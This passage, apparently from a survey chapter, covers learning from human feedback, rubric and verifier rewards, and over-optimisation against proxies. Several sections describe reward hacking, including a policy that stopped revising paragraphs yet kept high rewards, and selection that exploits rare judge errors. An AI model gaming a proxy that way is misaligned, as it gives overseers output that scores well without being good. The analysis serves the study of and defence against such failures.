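In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever users asked for, including questions, stories and rewritten text. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, one for every pair of answers. Success again meant that people preferred the answers, and labellers preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Open-ended requests like these have no reference answer to compare with, so the result shows that the labellers were more satisfied, and any further conclusion about the quality of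 the answers depends on their judgement.

### A virtual playroom

Two five-minute visits to a house are harder to compare than two summaries of the same post. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), when they trained a simulated character to follow spoken-style instructions in a virtual playhouse. A person typed questions or requests, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and the character responded. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a fuzzy request to put a ball close to a box. Inside the box is technically closest, but the speaker probably wants the ball beside it.

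The character first learned by imitating people who had played together. Without this stage it would have moved at random and talked nonsense, and people would have had nothing useful to judge.

The researchers then asked people to compare moments within the same session. Raters watched a recording and clicked wherever the character made progress or a mistake. For example, they gave a positive mark for picking up the tissue roll and a negative one for dropping it on the floor. A positive mark between two moments counted as a preference for the later moment, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one, so the Bradley–Terry formula still applied. The preference model learned to give each moment a value, and the character's reward at each step was the change in that value. The team collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions.

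People gave the finished character instructions for five minutes at a time and said whether it had done what they asked. It succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). The team also trained a character on six tasks that a program could score, such as putting one named object next to another. This character did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave the instructions.

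A separate test of tower building showed that fresh comparisons help. The character that only imitated people built the requested tower 28% of the time. Its success rate rose to 57% after one round of feedback and reinforcement learning and 72% after a second, compared with 61% for human players. Each round used more than 50,000 new sessions on this single skill, so we can infer little about how much data the method would need to improve a character at everything.

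Abramson and colleagues identify a weakness in marking progress moment by moment. Raters tend to notice what is going well or badly right now, so a character trained on their marks may avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach a more distant goal. For example, someone redecorating a living room has to move the furniture out first, which makes the room worse for a while.

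### Building houses in Minecraft

Atari games and simple robotics tasks have a hidden advantage as tests, because the environment itself gives away much of the goal. In many Atari games a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so a system that merely looks for new experiences can score well without any reward. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, wanted tasks without such hints, and chose the video game Minecraft because people pursue so many different goals in it. Their competition, MineRL BASALT, described four tasks in plain English and supplied no scoring program:

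- Find a cave.
- Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- Build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Entrants could use almost any method, and the organisers gave them recordings of people doing the tasks. A person watched videos of two systems attempting the same task and said which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess, turned these judgements into scores.

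*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three teams used different methods. The winning team, KAIROS, combined hand-written rules with a network that recognised caves, water and animals and another that had learned to navigate by imitation. The second team, obsidian, relied entirely on imitating the recordings. The third, NotYourRL, tried a preference model but ran short of time and generated the comparisons automatically, for example by always preferring a human's clip to a machine's. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but a model can learn to tell people from machines without learning what makes one attempt at a task better than another. Training on it didn't visibly improve the system's behaviour, and the team left it out of its entry.

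Nobody made much progress on the house in 2021. For the 2022 competition, the organisers provided a stronger starting point, VPT, a model that could already move around and explore the Minecraft world. They also had two expert players do the tasks for comparison. The scores below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). They are relative to the other entries, so they can't be compared with the 2021 scores.

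| 2022 entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | 1.94 and 2.52 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 2.52 and 2.46 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 2.17 and 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (imitation and preferences) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
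| KABasalt (imitation and preferences) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by programming as much of each task as it could. Its members noticed that all four tasks involve walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. They trained networks to spot the targets and wrote scripts for much of the rest, including fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the recordings for the situation most like the current one and copied what the human player had done.

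KAIROS, the previous winner, switched to a system that learned from demonstrations and human preferences, and finished slightly below the organisers' baseline. KABasalt, which also used preferences, did about the same. These results are weak evidence against preference models in general, because the rules limited the final training to four days on one graphics processor, with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, while DeepMind's team had millions of marks. Comparisons also provide little information when both attempts fail, for example when neither house has a finished wall. In 2022, judges called 44% of the house comparisons a draw.

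Human judging revealed faults that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the 2022 competition, breaks the verdicts down by question. GoUp's system created waterfalls almost as often as people did, which a program could have checked. It did badly on every other question, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. By the end of 2023, no system had matched human players on the four tasks.

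### Preference models that reason before scoring

Language-model developers now commonly combine preference models with verifiers. DeepSeek, for instance, trained R1 with programmed checks on mathematics and code and preference models on general requests. The standard preference model still resembles the one from 2020, a language model adapted to return a number after reading an answer once.

In 2025, several research groups began training preference models that write out their reasoning before giving a score or verdict. Such a model might redo a calculation, check whether the answer dealt with every part of the question, or write its own list of criteria and apply them. Developers can train this reasoning by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict matches a recorded human choice. Even when the question is fuzzy, such as which of two replies is kinder, they can check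 whether the model correctly predicted which one a particular labeller picked.

Scoring with reasoning takes more compute, because the model has to write text for every attempt it judges. Reasoning should help most where labellers would agree after a careful check, as with an arithmetic slip in a long reply, and less where their preferences differ. If 73% of people prefer one reply and 27% the other, even a perfect model will match a randomly chosen person's verdict only 73% of the time. And if most labellers prefer the more confident of two answers when it is wrong, training rewards the model for preferring it too.

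## What else can stand in for the goal, and how is a proxy chosen?

Training a preference model is only one way to score work that no program can mark. Developers can also reward the parts of a task that a program can check, compare each attempt with a known good answer, have a judge model apply a rubric (a written list of criteria), or combine these methods. Each proxy misses a different part of the goal, and some cost far more than others. Most of the experiments described here trained small language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how the methods compare than of what the strongest systems can do.

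### Checkable fragments of the task

The easiest proxy to use rewards only what a program can check. For example, a program that counts a poem's verses will pass a terrible poem if it has the right number. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, point out that training only on instructions with checkable answers leaves out style and whether the reply keeps to the topic.

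How much this matters depends on how much of the goal the checks cover. Tests on thousands of varied orders would cover most of what a shop owner wants from her tax software, but counting a poem's verses covers almost nothing that makes it worth reading. Hand-written cost functions add up penalties for measurable faults, so they too cover only the part of the goal that can be measured.

### Closeness to a known good answer

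Many fuzzy questions come with an answer that somebody already considers good, such as a doctor's reply or an author's final version of a paragraph. A developer can reward the policy for attempts that are close to this reference answer. An expert then has to write only one answer per question, however many attempts the policy makes.

Deciding whether two answers match can be hard, even in mathematics. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checking programs on 750 answers to problems whose solutions can take awkward forms. The strictest program accepted only 10% of the correct answers. The best accepted 68% of them and no wrong ones. Another had trouble when an answer gave the right items in a different order. *AutoVerifier* (2026) adds that exact matching becomes less adequate as models write longer and more varied responses.

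For longer texts, a program can measure how many words an attempt shares with the reference in the same order. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used this measure to train a model to revise scientific paragraphs in response to reviewers' comments. Its revisions won only 40.8% of comparisons with those of the untrained model, so the training had made it worse.

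A judge model can recognise matching answers that a simple program misses. Su, Yu and colleagues (*Crossing the Reward Bridge*, 2026) took university exam questions on subjects from medicine to law and removed the multiple-choice options. They trained a small language model to compare the last line of each attempt with the official answer. The reward is the judge's probability that the attempt is correct, counting only the two answers "correct" and "wrong". If the judge gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

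A policy trained with exact matching scored 24.2% on the exam. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts raised this to 27.3%, and its probabilities raised it to 31.2%. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. The score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge, but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

These results probably overstate the judge's advantage, because the larger model used to train the judge also graded the test answers. On outside benchmarks, the policy trained with the judge beat the one trained with exact matching by only 1.0 percentage point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general knowledge. The judge also needs to be competent. When Su and colleagues used an untrained judge of the same size, training lowered the policy's score from 15.0% to 10.9%.

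### Rewarding reasoning that makes the good answer more probable

Some methods use a reference answer without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning, the trainer places the reference answer after it, and the reward depends on the probability the policy then assigns to that answer. Suppose a policy writes two chains of thought about a legal question. It gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 after the first and 0.15 after the second. The first chain gets the higher reward, and nobody has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing as the reference.

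*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduces a method of this kind called JEPO, intended for answers that no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify. Ideally, training would raise the total probability of the reference answer *a* to question *x*, counting every chain of thought *c* that the policy might write. Nobody can list every chain, so JEPO raises a lower bound:

log Σ π(*c*|*x*) π(*a*|*x*, *c*) ≥ Σ π(*c*|*x*) log π(*a*|*x*, *c*)

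Both sums run over all chains. The right-hand side is an average, so a trainer can estimate it from a few samples. If the policy wrote only the two chains above, each equally often, the left side would be log 0.375, or −0.98, and the right side −1.20.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a related method, VeriFree, and compares it mainly with training that uses a small language model as the verifier.

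Long answers are a problem for these methods because the reasoning barely changes the probability of most tokens. If better reasoning raises the probability of four tokens by 0.5 each in a 200-token answer, the average probability rises by only 0.01. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that typically only 2–3% of the tokens in a reference answer depended noticeably on the reasoning. In one of their examples, plain averaging favoured a chain of thought that gave up over one that revised the paragraph almost correctly.

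The Direct Reasoning Optimization method gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies a lot from one reasoning chain to another. The table shows how often models trained on different rewards beat the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Revising paragraphs | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Average log-probability of the reference, as in VeriFree | 49.5% | 48.0% |
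| Average probability of the reference | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Rubric score | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| Weighted probability of the reference | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Weighted probability, with a rubric as a gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| The same, trained only on the most informative questions | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran all the methods with the same training algorithm, so the VeriFree row isn't a test of the original system. They added the gate because the model sometimes stopped revising paragraphs and still earned high rewards. A judge checks the attempts at each question against a few yes-or-no criteria. The trainer discards all the attempts at a question if no attempt meets one of the criteria, or if the highest-scoring attempts fail too many of them. When the researchers added the criteria to the reward instead of using them as a gate, the results were worse and the model again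 stopped revising.

All of these methods need a good reference answer, and they can undervalue an equally good answer that looks different. This problem is minor for an exam question but serious for a living room, which could be pleasant in many ways. The quality of the reference also matters. When a language model wrote the reference revisions, the win rate on paragraphs fell from 63.7% to 57.4%.

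### How a rubric turns criteria into a score

A rubric describes what a good answer should do without fixing its wording, so very different answers can score well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric gives separate grades for several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

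Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, turn yes-or-no criteria into a reward with a weighted average:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. An ordinary verifier is the special case with one criterion, such as "the answer equals 42".

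Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has had a cough for six weeks and coughed up blood this morning. In answer A, the assistant calmly tells her to see a doctor today because coughing up blood needs prompt investigation. Answer B is a warm, well-organised account of the possible causes, with sensible questions about her other symptoms but no advice to see anyone. The weights below come from Gunjal and colleagues, who used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

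| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to see a doctor today | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids a firm diagnosis | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the main possible causes | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Asks about fever, weight loss and smoking | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Has a calm, kind tone | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted score | 3.6 in total | 2.2 / 3.6 = 0.61 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

B wins, although a doctor would almost certainly prefer A. Every criterion is reasonable, but adding them up lets two useful extras outweigh the omission of what the woman most needs to hear. A judge that uses the same list but scores each answer as a whole might give A eight out of ten and B three.

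Raising the first weight above 1.4 would fix this case, as would giving zero to any answer that fails the first criterion. But neither change would help with a third answer that meets all five criteria and then adds that the appointment can wait until next month if she is busy. That answer could get full marks when scored item by item, because no single criterion covers a contradiction between two parts of an answer.

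When a judge scores the whole answer at once, developers can't see how it weighed the criteria, and any bias it has towards long or fluent answers can affect the score more. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues argue in *Compute as Teacher* (2026) that a narrow question, such as whether a reply recommends seeing a professional, is easier to answer consistently than whether the reply is good. When each criterion is judged separately, developers can also see which ones an answer failed.

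### Four experiments with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring. They used language models to write a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria, for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using a judge model to score 16 attempts at each question. Judging the whole answer with the rubric in view gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10, this method gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

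HealthBench resembles the training because both use rubrics and the same judge model scored both. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller, but it is more independent evidence. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual questions. In another test, what the rubric covered mattered more than its exact weights. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), but using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

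Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. To find useful criteria, they had small models answer each request, then asked a larger model to list the ways such answers could fail. The larger model also scored new answers from 0 to 100 on every item. When an item could be checked exactly, the larger model also wrote a program to check it, and the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score. Averaging is an odd choice for exact checks, because an answer that fails the program's check for a required word still gets 40 on that item if the model gave it 80.

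The researchers used the checklist scores to label one answer in each pair as better, then trained a model directly on the pairs. Of the automatic methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. In early trials, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a general criterion about addressing the request directly.

A third approach trains the rubric writer as well. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which starts with two copies of the same small language model. One writes a rubric for a request, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. If the choice matches a recorded preference, the model being trained receives a reward. The researchers first train the judge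 with the rubric writer fixed, then the writer with the judge fixed, and repeat.

Rubric-ARM predicted preferences correctly 74.8% of the time on average across several benchmarks. An earlier system that trained the rubric writer and the judge separately reached 70.1%, and the same small model without this training reached 58.9%. Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%, probably because a weak judge gives unreliable feedback on which rubrics are useful. Rubric-ARM is a preference model that writes down its criteria before choosing, so its rubrics can pick up any bias that the labellers share.

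*Compute as Teacher* tests whether a model can write rubrics without preferences or reference answers. The model being trained makes eight attempts at a question, and a frozen copy of the starting model combines them into one answer. This copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing the combined answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, checks each attempt against the criteria. Each attempt's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

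Jayalath and colleagues trained three models on medical conversations this way, and the models improved by up to 30%. On two of the three, the self-written rubrics worked about as well as rubrics by physicians, even though the test used physicians' criteria. However, the models weren't learning entirely from themselves, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, graded their attempts. It also graded the test. The method stops helping once the eight attempts become similar, since there is little left to combine. If none of the eight mentions a danger, the combined answer and its rubric will probably omit it too.

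### Combining a verifier with a preference model

If a verifier rejects all 16 attempts at a problem, the policy learns nothing from them, because common training methods reward an attempt for scoring higher than others in its group. A preference model can still rank the failed attempts, but it may rank a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one. Tao and colleagues found that a preference model for mathematics with a low passing score accepted 92% of correct answers, but also 46% of wrong ones.

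In their method, HERO, the verifier's verdict sets the range an attempt's reward falls in, and the preference model's score sets its place within that range. With one possible setting, rejected attempts get between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones get between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the verifier accepts two attempts that the preference model scores at 5 and 2, and rejects two that the preference model scores at 6 and 1. The accepted attempts get rewards of 1.1 and 0.9, and the rejected ones get 0.1 and −0.1, so the attempt with the highest preference score comes third. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the preference model's scores vary widely, since these offer more to learn.

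On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 66.3 after training with HERO, compared with 57.1 after training with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the preference model alone. Simply blending the verifier's scores with the preference model's tended to make training unstable.

HERO still relies on the verifier for the most important division, between correct and incorrect answers. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its unusual format, the answer stays in the lower reward range, however highly the preference model scores it. The experiments also cover only mathematics, where a verifier can check the main goal. In interior design, most of the reward would have to come from the preference model.

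### Does the proxy agree with experts about the best work?

A developer choosing a proxy can start by checking how often it agrees with experts on cases not used to build it. The overall rate of agreement can mislead, because most test sets contain many easy comparisons. Suppose a proxy agrees with experts on 95% of pairs where one answer is clearly bad, but on only 55% of pairs where both are good. If four-fifths of the test pairs are easy, overall agreement is 87%. But the policy soon learns to avoid clearly bad answers during training, which leaves the proxy comparing good answers, where it does little better than chance.

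Developers should therefore test the highest-scoring outputs separately. They can generate many answers, keep the top few, and ask experts to rank them without seeing the scores.

The studies above mostly report easier tests. Su and colleagues found that two strong language models agreed very closely with each other (kappas above 0.85) and strongly with human graders on 500 answers. But the reference answers averaged only about four words for the exam questions and 30 to 50 words for the mathematics problems. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs, each containing a medical answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and helped small ones most, but noticing a planted fault is easier than choosing between two good answers.

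Rubric-ARM's accuracy fell as the comparisons got harder, from 89.4% on ordinary chat to 79.6% on a harder set and 63.2% on creative writing, where guessing would give 50%. None of these results measures agreement with experts on the best outputs alone, so it is uncertain how well these proxies would guide a policy that is already good.

### Can search raise the score without raising quality?

A proxy that ranks ordinary answers well may fail when a system searches for high scores. A developer can test this before training by having a model write 64 answers to each of several hundred questions. For each question, the developer takes the answer the proxy scores highest from sets of 1, 4, 16 and all 64 answers, and experts rate these answers without knowing which set each came from. The proxy's scores will rise as the sets get larger. If the experts' ratings stop rising, stronger optimisation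 against that proxy is unlikely to help.

Training runs provide similar evidence. With exact matching, more training data led to a worse policy in the experiment by Su and colleagues. Training on word overlap made revisions worse than no training. Rubric-ARM did better, with average benchmark performance rising through three rounds of training, but the benchmarks were automated, and three rounds may be too few to show the effect of much longer training.

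### What does each score cost?

Over a long training run, small differences in the time each score takes add up. Xu, Liu and colleagues timed several judges on 100 samples. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds, while a judge of similar size that writes longer reasoning took 260. At these speeds, a million samples would take about 93 hours with Rubric-ARM and about 720 hours with the other judge.

Grading with a rubric can require many more calls to a judge than there are attempts. *Compute as Teacher* uses at least 40 for each question, because it checks eight attempts against five or more criteria, although each check needs only a yes or no. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for every item, so a six-item checklist required 150 scores per answer. They report that fewer scores would be enough, with a modest loss of accuracy. Judging the answer as a whole, with the rubric in view, can take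 a single call.

A plain preference model is cheap to run, but people must first supply thousands of comparisons. Methods that score by the probability of a reference answer need no judge during training, but someone has to provide that answer for every question. A developer should therefore compare the total cost of a run, including experts' time, not just the cost of each score. Paying more per score can be worthwhile if the result is good enough to reduce the number of attempts needed.

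### Who writes the criteria?

Hiring experts to write rubrics is expensive, and people often can't fully explain their judgements, as the study of business proposals showed. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from several sources by training models on each and testing them on HealthBench. Models trained on rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. Those trained on rubrics written by a language model scored 32.0% when the rubric writer saw only the question, and 35.9% when it also saw a reference answer. It may therefore be more efficient to ask a doctor for a good reply and have a model extract the criteria than to ask the doctor to list them.

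Someone still needs to check automatically written rubrics for errors. One chemistry question in the training set for *Rubrics as Rewards* is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives a high weight to explaining how immulcifiers work. A chemist would have noticed the error immediately. Without that check, a policy trained on the rubric would learn to explain a substance that doesn't exist.

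For some goals, expertise isn't enough to decide which criteria to list. A designer can write criteria for a practical living room, but only the people who live there can decide whether a quiet reading corner matters more than space for guests. Any rubric includes a decision about what matters more, even if a model wrote it.

### Where a plain preference model still does better

Viswanathan and colleagues claim in their paper's title that checklists are better than reward models (another name for preference models), but their results support this only for some tasks. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on pairs labelled by different proxies. Skywork is a plain preference model with 27 billion parameters. IFEval tests precise formatting instructions, InFoBench tests open-ended requests with several requirements, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare general replies with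 those of another model.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 |

Checklists did better than Skywork when the request contained definite requirements. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, although its AlpacaEval lead falls from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for reply length. A likely reason for Skywork's lead on these two tests is that people's comparisons reflect qualities that a checklist drawn from the request leaves out, such as whether a reply is pleasant to read.

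Rubric-ARM beat Skywork on all four benchmarks, so writing down criteria doesn't have to mean losing those qualities. But it learned to write its rubrics from preference data. Comparisons are still a sensible place to start for a goal such as a pleasant conversation, where people can easily say which of two replies they like but struggle to say why. Explicit criteria are most useful when an answer must include particular things, or when developers need to see why it scored badly.

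## What goes wrong when a system is optimised hard against a proxy?

A proxy that ranks ordinary work correctly can still give its highest scores to the wrong outputs, and training moves a policy towards those outputs. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Over-optimisation means continuing to train after higher proxy scores stop meaning better results. How soon a policy reaches that point, and how much its results worsen afterwards, depend largely on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

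### Picking the best of a hundred

Selection is the simplest form of optimisation. A model writes 100 answers, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect judge would pick an answer with an expected quality of about 2.5.

A real judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If the errors are also normal, with standard deviation σ, and have nothing to do with quality, then

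expected true quality of the winner ≈ 2.5 / √(1 + σ²)

This gives about 1.8 when σ = 1 and about 0.8 when σ = 3. The winner's score is far higher, averaging 7.9 when σ = 3, because the winning answer is usually a fairly good one that the judge happened to overrate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that the share of a high score that reflects real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error, which is one tenth when σ = 3.

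A developer who trusts the score will expect a better answer than they get, but in this model searching harder never makes the answer worse on average. Even with the noisier judge, the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 is better on average than the top-scoring answer out of 100.

### Rare but enormous errors

Now suppose the judge scores answers exactly, except that one answer in a thousand triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of 100 to 10,000 points. A batch of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the judge usually picks the best answer. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the one with the largest bonus wins even though its quality is only average.

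| Answers to choose from | Perfect judge | Normal error, σ = 1 | Normal error, σ = 3 | Exact judge with a rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of what remains falls back to that of an output picked at random. If the error is independent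 and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit instead. (Both proofs need slightly stronger versions of "heavy" and "light" than the definition above.)

A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the starting policy would write a certain answer once in a trillion attempts, and the preference model wrongly scores it at a million points. If the trained policy writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts, its average reward rises by 100 points, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.002. The other 9,999 answers can be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, but not that training would find them.

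They also looked for heavy tails in two open preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most results looked roughly normal, and one test was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points for a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but rewards from the outside world may behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap the reward of a stock-trading system, but the system would then have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

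Even when a proxy's errors are light-tailed, optimising against it can fail if the errors depend on quality. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad work exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling work, so that her errors average zero at every level of quality. Almost all the highest scores will still go to middling work that she overrated, and no amount of searching for high scores will reliably find the outstanding work.

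### Something the proxy leaves out

A proxy may also leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

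Suppose the site starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Moving attention towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four values reach 5. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

In this example the loss stops there because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. People must want more of every attribute, and every attribute must draw on the same limited resources. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a very long way. The system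 must also keep optimising until it reaches the highest proxy score it can. Under these conditions, every fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually leaves people worse off, whatever algorithm does the optimising.

The conditions are strong, and real cases will often fail to meet one of them. For example, an omitted attribute need not decline if maintaining it takes no resources. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which even a proxy that includes everything people care about can be catastrophic.

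### The rise and fall of the true score

A developer can't tell from any of these results when to expect trouble in practice. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to measure this in 2022. Paying people to judge answers throughout many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a preference model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and the researchers treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which a developer normally can't see.

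They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, which means writing *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. (For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.) The gold score first rose and then fell, and these curves fitted the gain well:

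best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The numbers *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| Method | Gain peaks at | Size of the peak gain | The whole gain is gone at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d* = *a* / 2*b* | *a*² / 4*b* | twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) | *b* × e^(*a*/*b* − 1) | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

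With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

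Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because true quality keeps rising with the score under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues agree that the error must depend on quality, since the preference models they tested had light tails, but they also mention that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

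The experiment leaves out any gap between people's judgements and what they really want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

### Later measurements

Some newer methods skip the preference model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits their results well, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

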